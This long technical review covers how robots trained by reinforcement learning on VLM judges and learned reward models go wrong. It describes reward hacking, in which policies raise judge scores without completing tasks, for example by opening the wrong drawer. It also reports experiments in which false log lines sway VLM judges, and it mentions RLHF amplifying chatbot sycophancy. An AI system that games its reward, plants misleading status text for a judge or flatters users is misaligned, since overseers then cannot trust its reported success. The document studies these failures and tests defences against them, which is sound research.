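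This bias is fairly easy to neutralise. If the system shuffles the order, the preference for the second image becomes random error and pushes p towards 0.5. If the system always showed the current goal second, a judge like Ovis2 would almost never replace it. Chen and colleagues' own reward model is stricter and counts a change as progress only if the comparison gives a consistent answer in both orders. Performance dropped notably when they removed this check.

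Other errors come from the picture. A fixed camera loses depth, so two different drawer positions may look the same from the front. It can also be debatable which frame is better. One may show a firm grip on a nearly shut drawer, and another a slightly wider opening with no grip. A judge that favors the grip will choose the first frame each time, so asking again will not reveal that the person wanted the wider opening.

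Asking a judge the same question again gives a rough idea of how much of its error is random. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) showed three recent VLMs clips of robots moving away from a task's goal and asked whether the robot was moving towards the goal or away from it. The judges got 11% to 22% of these clips wrong. When they repeated the question for clips that a judge had got right, its verdict changed only 5% to 7% of the time. If all the errors were random, correct verdicts should have flipped about as often as the judges made errors. The clips in the repeat test were probably easier than average, because the judge also had to get them right when they were played in reverse. Even so, the difference suggests that the judges would repeat many of their errors if asked again.

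### Lucky winners and missing rivals

Two other mechanisms could let a wrong image keep the top rating. Both are inferences from GoalLadder's design, not experimental findings, and the numbers below are illustrations.

The first is the *optimiser's curse*. When a system picks the best of many options by noisy ratings, the winner tends to be overrated, because an error that raises an option's rating also helps it win. Suppose that one right image should be rated 1,050 and nine wrong ones 1,000, and that the random error in each rating is typically 50 points, which is close to what GoalLadder's constants produce. Any particular wrong image outranks the right one only 24% of the time. But the right image has to beat all nine, whose highest rating averages about 1,074, so it comes top only about a third of the time.

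A lead that comes purely from luck does not last. About half of it disappears after 15 further comparisons for that image, which takes one or two changes of target. The curse is more serious when the VLM's errors are systematic. GoalLadder spends about half of its roughly 4,500 queries on screening new frames. If one frame in 500 shows a shut drawer at an angle that makes it look open, the VLM will screen four or five such frames during training. If it accepts even one, repeated comparisons will confirm the mistake. Screening more frames raises the chance of finding a good one, but it also produces more frames that the VLM misjudges.

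A wrong image can also keep the top rating because an agent that trains to match it spends more time near it, and so records fewer frames that could replace it. GoalLadder screens 50 frames in each period between target changes. Suppose the arm initially knocks the drawer open by accident, and 2% of frames show it open. About one good frame is then screened per period. If training on a "gripper on the handle" image cuts that share to 0.1%, a good frame turns up only once in about 20 periods, or 100,000 steps. The replay buffer may contain an earlier frame of the open drawer, but GoalLadder draws new candidates only from the latest episode, so it cannot select that frame.

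Several features of the method make a wrong image less likely to keep the top rating. SAC keeps some randomness in the arm's movements, and the store keeps ten candidates, so a good frame from early in training may still be there. In the window task, no frame stood out for about 50,000 steps, and then a clearly better one appeared. A partly correct target can also help, since an arm holding the handle is more likely to open the drawer by accident than one waving in the air. The danger is greatest when the wrong image leads the arm away from the task, for example by showing it in a position from which it cannot reach the handle.

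### Training on a judge's mistakes

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a robot learns only from rewards based on the progress a VLM judge reports. The robots started with random actions and attempted 40 tasks, 34 in simulators and six on a real arm. The researchers trained one of the judges, also called SOLE-R1, an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons about robot videos step by step. Robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the judge, on seven with GPT-5, and on five with Gemini.

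For every task, Schroeder and colleagues compared true success with perceived success, meaning the highest progress the judge reported during an attempt, averaged over attempts. When both were low, the judge correctly reported little progress, but its reward was too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. When perceived success was high and true success low, the robot had learned to raise the score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Most failures with SOLE-R1 came from flat or noisy rewards, while most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini judges came from reward hacking.

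Using the highest score in each attempt exaggerates the problem somewhat, because even a judge with purely random errors will sometimes give a high score. But a policy cannot learn to exploit random errors, because no behaviour reliably produces them. If the score rises steadily during training while true success stays near zero, the judge must be making errors that the robot can reproduce.

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 recorded attempts by hand and assigned each failure to one main type of error:

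| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a brief event, such as a latch releasing | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Misjudging an object that the camera shows only partly | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Crediting an appearance that usually goes with success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reporting a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
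| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

Missed events, partial views and misleading appearances affected every judge. The main difference was that GPT-5 and the Gemini models reported success against the evidence more often than SOLE-R1 did. They mistook a gripper blocking the view of an object for one lifting it, or a gripper close to an object for one holding it. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the sample is small and the reviewers were judging their own model against its competitors. But the difference is large and consistent with the training results.

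*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) gives a simpler example. A simulated arm had to pick up a nut and put it in place, and it earned a reward whenever an off-the-shelf VLM judged the task complete. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task in any of five runs. The VLM often reported success too early, sometimes while the arm was still picking up the nut. The equivalent for GoalLadder would be a judge that prefers an image of a hand on the handle to an image of an open drawer.

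In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error without training a robot. They asked 22 VLMs to score 2,831 recordings of real robots from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and a person checked the correct score for each recording. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 levels on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. The error varied widely between scenes. GPT-5's was 0.28 on one collection of recordings and 1.37 on another. A robot usually trains in one scene, so the VLM may score it much more or less accurately than the overall average suggests, and practising longer in the same scene will not change that.

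The most striking mistakes came from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer shut and 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened it. Ranking the attempts by these scores would put the failed one first. Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe the videos. For the failed attempt, it described fingers closing around the handle and an arm pulling back. For the successful one, its description stopped with the gripper about to grasp. They suggest that the model filled in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence, which would explain why it recognised the objects correctly but got the outcome wrong.

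One likely cause is that judges see too few failures in training, since large collections of robot recordings mostly contain successful demonstrations. When Schroeder and colleagues left real failed attempts out of SOLE-R1's training data, reward hacking increased substantially. Robots earned credit for hovering near an object or hiding a failure from the camera. Lee and colleagues created extra examples of failure by cutting successful videos short and by pairing videos with instructions that the robot had not carried out. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller judge rose from 0.85 to 1.45 levels.

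### A false line of text

Text beside the images can also bias a judge. Zhao and Yang added a sentence to each clip, presented as a line from the robot's log, that falsely claimed the robot was making progress on the task. For comparison, they used a neutral sentence about how the camera had recorded the frames. They counted only clips that a judge had assessed correctly when they were played both forwards and in reverse. This check mattered because a judge might otherwise have guessed the answer without following the movement. Of the 120 clips that showed the robot making progress, 97 came from the start of a recording, compared with three of the 120 that showed it losing progress.

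The false line overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than the neutral one did, by about 10 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 19 for Qwen3.7 Flash and 35 for GPT-6.1 Sol. On the 56 clips that all three judges had got right, the effect on Gemini almost vanished. To find more persuasive lines, Zhao and Yang had another model write eight claims of completion for each task and kept the first one that changed the judge's verdict. These claims flipped 37 of Qwen's 73 correct verdicts, while lines about the logging software, selected the same way, flipped seven. The selected claims had no detectable effect on Gemini.

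GoalLadder's VLM receives an instruction and two images but no log, so this error cannot occur there. It could matter in a system where the robot's own software reports on its progress. A false status line would push every comparison in the same direction, and a policy that could influence the line might learn to claim success. Zhao and Yang did not train a policy to test this, but they found that warning the judge that the log may be inaccurate partly fixes the problem. Without the warning, the false progress line overturned 32 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 91 correct verdicts. With the warning, it overturned one. The warning also made judges respond less to true logs.

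### Better judges

Newer models have superseded most of the judges in these experiments. Google has moved from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4, and OpenAI from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2. Zhao and Yang's judges were recent in October 2026, but OpenAI has since followed GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol. The failure rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are therefore poor estimates of how often the best current judges would fail.

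Robots seem to learn better from more accurate judges. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between a judge's accuracy on recordings and the success of the policy trained on its scores. They also tested two judges on a real arm, starting from an existing policy. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and to 80% with their own 8-billion-parameter judge. Success at putting a toy monkey on a towel rose from 5% to 10% with Gemini and to 50% with their judge. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the differences are large.

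However, a newer general-purpose model is not always a better judge of robots. In the RoboReward ranking, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had average errors of 0.90 and 0.89, slightly worse than GPT-5. The smaller GPT-5 mini came second of 22 models with an average error of 0.69, behind Lee and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter judge.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had a more recent judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, rank three, four or five frames at once, and trained a reward model on the rankings. Their best set-up reached a mean final success rate of 86% on Metaworld tasks, and on opening a drawer it matched an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward. A ranking of five frames contains ten pairwise comparisons, so the method could give GoalLadder more comparisons per query and reduce its random errors. It would not remove systematic errors, because a judge that mistakes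 a shut drawer for an open one will also rank that frame too high.

Recent models still misjudge what a robot is doing. In the tests by Zhao and Yang, even without a log, Gemini 3.8 Flash misjudged 11% of the clips in which the robot lost ground, GPT-6.1 Sol 15% and Qwen3.7 Flash 22%. The judges saw at most 12 frames per clip at low image detail and used little or no reasoning, so other settings might have produced fewer errors. Even a small error rate can matter to GoalLadder, because a judge can be right about nearly all the candidates and consistently wrong about one, and a single overrated image is enough to produce a wrong target.

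### Stricter verdicts

A designer can also set a stricter standard for accepting a success. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated simulated videos of a robot's attempts, kept those that a VLM judged successful and trained the robot on them. They had already trained the VLM on real attempts with correct success labels. When asked a plain yes-or-no question about 40 hand-labelled attempts, it still accepted eight of the 18 failures and rejected seven of the 22 successes. They therefore accepted an attempt only if the VLM gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this substantially reduced the false positives.

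The plain question would be much less useful early in training, when success is rare. Suppose the robot succeeds in one in 20 attempts and the judge's error rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge would accept about 34 of the 50 successes and 422 of the 950 failures. More than nine in ten of the accepted attempts would be failures, even though the judge is better than chance at recognising both successes and failures.

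A stricter threshold will also reject some real successes. Guo and colleagues could accept that loss because they generated 500 simulated attempts per task in each round. After two rounds, the robot's average success across five real tasks had risen from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% when it trained only on its successful real attempts. These results reflect the whole method, including the simulated videos, so the gain can't all be attributed to the threshold. GoalLadder could apply the same idea by requiring a new frame to win several comparisons, in both orders, before it entered the store. But an agent that rarely opens the drawer produces too few good frames to reject many of them. A stricter threshold also does little to filter out errors that the judge makes with high confidence.

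Gumbsch and colleagues made the judge stricter by rewriting its instruction. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with a few successful demonstrations and cuts each one off at every possible point, which produces many examples of unfinished attempts. A second VLM looks at the judge's mistakes on these clips and proposes a new instruction, and the method keeps the new wording if it improves

score = true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

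The *true negative rate* is the share of unfinished attempts that the judge rejects, and the *true positive rate* is the share of finished ones that it accepts. The small weight on the second term shows how much more Gumbsch and colleagues worried about false positives. Because of that weight, an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores higher (1.00) than a far more useful one that accepts every finished attempt and rejects 98% of unfinished ones (0.99). To avoid getting stuck on "always reject", the method starts the search several times and keeps the best result. Gumbsch and colleagues report that the rewritten instructions improved learning in simulation and also worked on a real arm. The method does need someone to demonstrate the task and mark when it is complete, information that GoalLadder never receives.

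### Paying for change

Potential-based shaping accepts that the judge will be wrong and limits the damage. It needs a *sparse reward*, a true signal that the agent receives only when it completes the task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* trains a score Φ on a VLM's comparisons and uses it to give the agent extra guidance. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, its reward is

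R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where R is the true reward and γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when the score rises and pays it back when the score falls. If the score counts as zero at the end of the episode, all the extra payments add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that begins there gets the same total, so the extra payments cannot change which policy is best.

Suppose the judge scores the drawer task wrongly, giving 0.1 to the starting position, 0.8 to an arm posed at a shut drawer and 0.3 to an open drawer. The true reward is 1 for opening the drawer, and there is no discounting. An arm that takes the pose gains 0.7, earns nothing more while it stays there and loses 0.8 at the end, for a total of −0.1. An arm that opens the drawer gains 0.2, later loses 0.3 and collects the true reward, for a total of 0.9. If the system instead gave the arm the score as reward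 at every step, 500 steps in the pose would earn 400, while 500 steps beside an open drawer would earn 151, including the true reward.

Bad labels can still slow learning, because the guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how soon the agent will find it. The misled arm gets an immediate 0.7 for moving to the wrong pose, and it may spend a long time there before it opens the drawer by chance.

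To measure how bad labels affect training, the study replaced the VLM with a program that read the simulator's state and gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. It ran 20 training runs at each accuracy level on the task of opening a door. The agent generally learned faster with more accurate labels, and it began to do better than with the sparse reward alone at 60% accuracy. Below 50%, the labels tended to slow the early stages of training. But even when every label was wrong, the agent learned to open the door and eventually did better than with the sparse reward alone. This may be because even misleading rewards made the arm explore more.

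The program flipped labels at random, so the errors were random for most of the accuracy levels tested. With 60% accuracy, the reward model can still learn the right order by averaging over many comparisons, just as an Elo rating can. In the run where every label was wrong, the errors were systematic but unusual, because they reversed the entire task. A more realistic test would label nearly all images correctly but consistently overrate one kind of failure, such as a hand on the handle of a shut door. The guarantee covers that case too, but the experiment does not show how long the agent would take to recover.

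The results with a real VLM are more modest. Ovis2's labels were close to chance for opening a drawer or a door, and on those tasks the method did only slightly better than the sparse reward. Collecting five labels per batch gave the worst results, but on the four Metaworld tasks, collecting 10, 20 or 40 made little difference.

The main difficulty is obtaining the true reward. In a simulator, a program can read the drawer's position. On a real robot, someone has to install a sensor, watch the attempts or use another automatic judge. A VLM that decides when the task is complete can reintroduce the same false positives. In RoboReward's tests on a real arm, a person supplied the true reward, and only for successful attempts. Success rose from 10% to 90% for the drawer and from 5% to 75% for the toy monkey, higher than with either automatic judge. Training lasted 6,000 steps per task and each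 attempt lasted at most 70 steps, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts per task. A robot starting from random movements would probably need many more.

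## CriticHack: a robot that learns to open the wrong drawer

The robots in *CriticHack* have a reward model as their proxy instead of a goal image. The model scores an attempt using the instruction and frames from a video of the attempt. Luo and colleagues measured how often training leads a robot to one particular wrong outcome that its reward rates highly, which the GoalLadder experiments did not measure. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training increased how often the robot did this, but also how often it opened the upper drawer instead.

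### Three outcomes and three rewards

The upper drawer of the simulated cabinet starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if it leaves the middle drawer at least 54 millimetres open. An unsuccessful attempt is a *wrong-object failure* if the upper drawer ends up more than 20 millimetres further out than it began. Every remaining attempt is an "other failure", and most of these make little progress. The simulator supplies the drawers' positions, so the labels do not depend on the reward model.

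The robot runs a *diffusion policy*, a neural network that starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a short series of movements. After learning from demonstrations, it opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning over 5,040 attempts, with one reward at the end of each. They kept the starting policy, cabinet and training method the same and changed only the reward.

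One reward came from Robometer, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot body. It receives eight frames of an attempt and gives a probability that the robot has completed the instructed task. Another reward came from RoboReward-8B, the eight-billion-parameter model that Lee and colleagues trained. The control was the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer is open.

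Robometer looked well suited to avoiding this kind of mistake. Liang and colleagues had trained it to give a progress score of zero to videos paired with the wrong instruction. In their tests on a real arm, a competitor, RoboReward, often gave the top score to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object, and so reinforced them. The success rate in those tests rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

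### More right drawers and more wrong ones

The table shows the change from the starting policy, in percentage points, over 512 test attempts per trained policy.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The margins of error are around four points, so the +1.6 could easily be zero, but the increases under the two reward models are unlikely to be. Luo and colleagues ran Robometer training eight times, including three repeats on a second machine. Wrong-object failures rose by 7.4 to 13.5 points in these eight runs, and by at most 4.1 points in the eight runs on the completion signal.

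Training with Robometer made the robot better at opening drawers, but not at choosing the right one. Among attempts that ended in either a success or a wrong-object failure, 55% were successes before training, 52% after Robometer training, and 66% after training on the completion signal.

The success rate understates the problem because an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. Across the eight Robometer runs, the success rate rose by 10.0 points, and about half of that gain came from attempts that also pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 millimetres. With the completion signal, such attempts made up about a quarter of the gain.

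Liang and colleagues recommend using Robometer differently, by penalizing the robot for every step and ending the attempt once the probability of success passes 0.6. This made no real difference on the drawer task, and wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the 0.6 test ended 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also triggered earlier on the wrong drawer, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 on the right one, so the robot received a smaller penalty for opening the wrong drawer.

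Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real arm, in front of a cabinet with the same dimensions, without further training. Each condition had 120 trials. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% after training on the completion signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% after Robometer training and to 20.0% after training on the completion signal, so the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. The 14-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25), but the simulations showed a gap in the same direction.

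### An accuracy of .850

Someone deciding whether to trust a reward model would normally check whether it separates successes from failures. A common measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, but it fell to 0.539, barely better than guessing, when the only failures counted were wrong-object ones.

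The first figure can be high while the second is low because the overall AUROC is a weighted average. The starting policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those failures, or 17%, involved the wrong drawer. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was .914, so

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. Something close to that happened with a second starting policy, which had already been trained on both reward models. Across attempts by that policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (an AUROC of 0.372). The overall AUROC was still 0.813, even though 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts opened the wrong drawer.

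To find out what affects the score, Luo and colleagues rescored stored attempts with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the average score of attempts that had opened the middle drawer fell from .68 to .01. When the instruction was "open the top drawer", those attempts scored .75, while attempts that had opened the top drawer without completing the original task scored .60. So Robometer's score depends on the kind of action but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B made the same error.

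Luo and colleagues suggest training reward models on more examples of a robot performing the right action on the wrong object in the same scene. This is sensible, but both models had already seen mismatched instructions in training, and Lee and colleagues had included near misses. More examples might help, or the weakness might lie in the underlying vision-language model. Both reward models are built on models from the Qwen3-VL family, so their agreement is weaker evidence about reward models in general than it would be if they came from different families.

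### Why a small average error can be enough

The drawer example illustrates a general problem with learned reward functions. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025), which Luo and colleagues cite, shows that a policy trained on a reward model with low prediction error can still have high *regret*, meaning that it falls well short of the best policy available.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of training language models on people's preferences, explains that optimisation concentrates on behaviour the reward model overrates, so an error that is small on average can do a lot of damage. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the damage in terms of the reward model's error on its training data and a factor that grows as the policy moves towards behaviour that was rare in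 that data. If a reward model was trained mostly on successful recordings, its data could well contain few examples of a robot confidently opening the wrong drawer.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether more accurate reward models produce better language model policies. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, trained a language model on each, and treated each reward model in turn as the truth when judging the others. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.64 under reinforcement learning, but reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies that differed quite a lot in quality.

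This finding is compatible with the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found between a judge's accuracy and the success of the robot trained on it, although the two seem to conflict. They concluded that testing a reward model on stored recordings is an effective way to predict how training will turn out, but they measured only task success, which also rose in *CriticHack*. Their test could not have revealed an increase in wrong drawers because it did not count them separately.

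### How training reweights outcomes

Success and wrong-object failures rise together because of the way training shifts a policy away from its starting behaviour. Fine-tuning often includes a penalty for moving too far, and the training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and π is the new one. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much the new policy's mix of behaviour differs from the starting policy's. The number β sets the penalty for changing, so a large β means weak optimisation. If outcome c had the share p₀(c) before training and has p(c) afterwards, the divergence is the sum of p(c) × ln(p(c)/p₀(c)) over all outcomes.

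At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another gains nothing. This requires the quantity r(c) − β × ln(p(c)/p₀(c)), where r(c) is the reward, to be equal for every outcome. Rearranging gives

p(c) = p₀(c) × exp(r(c)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out this formula for language models. In their interpretation, the starting policy is a prior belief and the reward is evidence that updates it.

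The drawer task provides the numbers for an example. Robometer's average score on the starting policy's attempts was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 overall, which implies about .18 for other failures. With β set to 0.5 for illustration:

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean reward | exp(reward/β) | Share × exp(reward/β) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | .172 | .64 | 3.60 | .619 | 30% |
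| Wrong-object failure | .141 | .61 | 3.39 | .478 | 23% |
| Other failure | .687 | .18 | 1.43 | .985 | 47% |

Wrong-object failures increase by more than half, even though they score lower than successes. Scoring above the average is enough for them to increase, and the average is low because most attempts achieve very little.

For weak optimisation the rule becomes exact. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the new share is approximately

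p₀(c) × (1 + (r(c) − average reward)/β)

so an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average and less common if it scores below. Training on the completion signal avoids the problem because pulling out the upper drawer earns nothing under that signal.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for chatbots that endorse a user's false beliefs. Under weak optimisation, answers that endorse the false belief become more common if they earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it. The effect nearly disappears when the starting model almost never gives such answers, because there is little to amplify. Likewise, reweighting alone could not train a robot that never opened the wrong drawer to start opening it.

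The rule probably applies to goal images too, although nobody has tested it there. Under limited training, the robot can learn to reach a wrong state that matches the image better than its usual attempts do, even if the finished task would match best. For example, an open upper drawer with the arm beside it may look more like the goal image than a shut cabinet does.

### Stronger optimisation

An outcome becomes more common only while its score is above the average, and the average rises as optimisation gets stronger. In the example, it has risen from .32 to .42 when β reaches 0.5. Wrong-object failures become more common until the average reaches their score of .61, when they make up about 37% of attempts. After that they decline and successes replace them, because successes score higher, though by only .03.

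Training harder can lower the success rate because scores vary between attempts with the same outcome, whereas the example treats them as constant. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so if those belong to wrong-object failures, strong optimisation replaces successes with failures. Luo and colleagues saw this in a simpler set-up, where they froze the policy and trained only a selector to choose which of 24 fixed noise sequences the policy started from. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. Checking the success rate would have caught the problem in this case.

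To allow for variation within outcomes, Luo and colleagues also reweighted each of the starting policy's 512 attempts individually, choosing β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. The calculation gave increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over eight runs. Reweighting can only change how often the robot does things it already did, whereas training the whole network can create new behaviour, which may explain why the calculated increase in wrong-object failures was too low. The formula is also only an approximation for the main experiments, which limited the size of each update instead of solving the penalised problem exactly.

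The paired test attempts fit the explanation well. With the second starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared each test attempt before and after training, over five Robometer runs. Of the attempts that had previously failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Former successes contributed hardly anything to the increase in wrong-object failures, since 45 successes became wrong-object failures while 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

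### When the wrong cube competes with the right one

Comparing the score of a wrong-object failure with the average over all attempts is right only if such a failure can replace any other attempt. In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of almost the same red nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so learning to prefer one position would replace target stacks with decoy stacks, or the reverse. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the scores of target stacks and decoy stacks directly.

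Robometer gave higher scores to whichever cube came from the second of the two positions. With the decoy present, its scores averaged 0.67 for wrong-object stacks and 0.55 for correct ones. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong-object stacks would increase, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. Training on a signal for correct stacks eliminated wrong-object stacks.

When the two cubes swapped places, the same positional bias favoured the target. Wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero under Robometer, and success rose above 80%. A third arrangement, which mixed near-red and blue decoys, gave a similar result, again as predicted. Someone who tested only the swapped arrangement could have concluded that Robometer reliably distinguishes the two reds, when the target was just in the position that Robometer scores higher.

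### Checking a reward before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so it can serve as a warning before any training. Someone collects one batch of attempts from the starting policy, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, roughly a tenth or less of the number used in one training run. A person could label that many videos of a real robot by hand.

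The check was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the whole policy network. It predicted an increase in five studies and no increase in the other four, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. It also gave the right warning on videos from the real arm, where Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of .59, compared with .10 for all its attempts. In the simpler set-up with the frozen policy, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of .89 over 26 settings, after Luo and colleagues matched the strength of optimisation to each run.

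Nine out of nine is impressive, but the nine studies cover only two tasks and share starting policies and a training method. Choosing the right comparison also takes some understanding of the policy. In the swapped stacking arrangement, decoy stacks scored about .52 and the average attempt .34, so comparing the decoys with all attempts would have raised a false alarm. Someone with a new task would need to work out which outcomes can replace each other before trusting the check's result. The check also covers only the kinds of failure that a person has thought to label.

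Both drawer policies failed most of the time at the start, which matters under the rule. Suppose a robot began with 90% successes, 5% wrong-object failures and 5% other failures, and Robometer's average score for each outcome stayed the same. The overall average would be about .616, just above the .61 for wrong-object failures, so weak optimisation would make those failures slightly rarer. The danger should therefore be greatest when a robot is still bad at its task, which is also when reinforcement learning can help most.

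### Putting the other drawers back

If the check raises a warning, training more gently only delays the problem. With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures rose at each of the four checkpoints.

One remedy is to train a small classifier on labelled attempts and use its score as the reward. Luo and colleagues fitted one to 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled. It scored wrong-object failures below average, and training on it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing those failures. Multiplying its score by Robometer's did not help further. But the classifier is specific to the task and needs labels, and avoiding labels is the main reason to use a general reward model.

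The other remedy needs no outcome labels. After each attempt, the system returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position in the simulator, re-renders the eight frames and gives them to the same Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its starting position, so the attempt loses the credit for moving it. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27, while successful attempts kept nearly all of their score.

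Training on this *re-rendered reward* raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about as much as the completion signal did. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared. When Luo and colleagues redrew the frames without moving anything back, wrong-object failures increased as before, so it was the reset that prevented the increase. On the real arm, policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and the right one in 18.3%.

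A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved more than a millimetre, failed badly. The starting policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and after training on the rule the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

The method needs a simulator that can restore the scene and re-render it, which is not possible with an ordinary recording of a real robot. It also assumes that objects missing from the instruction do not affect the result. If the robot had to move a box to reach the drawer, the new frames would put the box back in the way, perhaps with the arm passing through it. The re-rendered reward no longer rewards the robot for disturbing other objects, but it does not penalise the robot for doing so either. If the arm knocked over a vase, the vase would be upright again in the frames that Robometer scores. The share of attempts that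 opened the upper drawer, whether or not the task succeeded, still rose by 4.7 points, about as much as under the completion signal.

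## Goal images made by image generators

GoalLadder picks its target from frames the robot's camera has recorded, so it has no picture of an open drawer until the arm happens to open one. Before training starts, an image generator can make that picture from a photograph of the shut drawer and the instruction. Unlike a camera frame, however, a generated image may show something that never happened. It can show the wrong drawer open or leave out the glass on top of the cabinet, and still look like a flawless photograph.

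### Editing the starting scene

*Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LfVoid, an early system of this kind. For each task, LfVoid edits pictures of randomly arranged starting scenes to produce 1,024 goal images. An agent then uses these images for reinforcement learning, without demonstrations or a hand-written reward.

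In one task, a simulated arm has to wipe marks off a table. LfVoid changes the caption from a table "with markings on it" to one "with nothing on it" and regenerates the picture. To preserve the layout, most of the generation steps reuse the original picture's attention maps, which link each word of the caption to a region of the image. Moving an object is harder because the generator handles spatial relationships poorly. To show a cube in a new place, LfVoid needs a person to mark the destination with a bounding box, so the person specifies most of the goal and the generator fills in the picture.

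The reward comes from a group of *discriminators*, networks that learn to tell the edited images apart from frames of the agent's recent attempts. The more a new frame resembles the edited images, the higher the reward. This approach adapts VICE, an earlier method that learns a reward from pictures of success.

Gao and colleagues compared LfVoid with three alternatives in simulation. The first used CLIP to score how well each frame matched the instruction. The second and third used the same discriminators as LfVoid, but the second took its goal images from InstructPix2Pix, a general-purpose image editor, and the third used real pictures of the finished task.

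| Task | CLIP | InstructPix2Pix | LfVoid | Real goal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks wiped away, out of 100 | 0 | 1.7 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| Turning a light from red to green | 10% | 0% | 75% | 93.3% |
| Pushing a cube to a target | 12.5% | 3.3% | 27.9% | 30.0% |

LfVoid's images were nearly as useful as real ones for wiping and pushing. The 75% success rate on the light task is less certain because the reported spread is 50 points either way. Three runs that always succeeded and one that never did would give exactly those figures.

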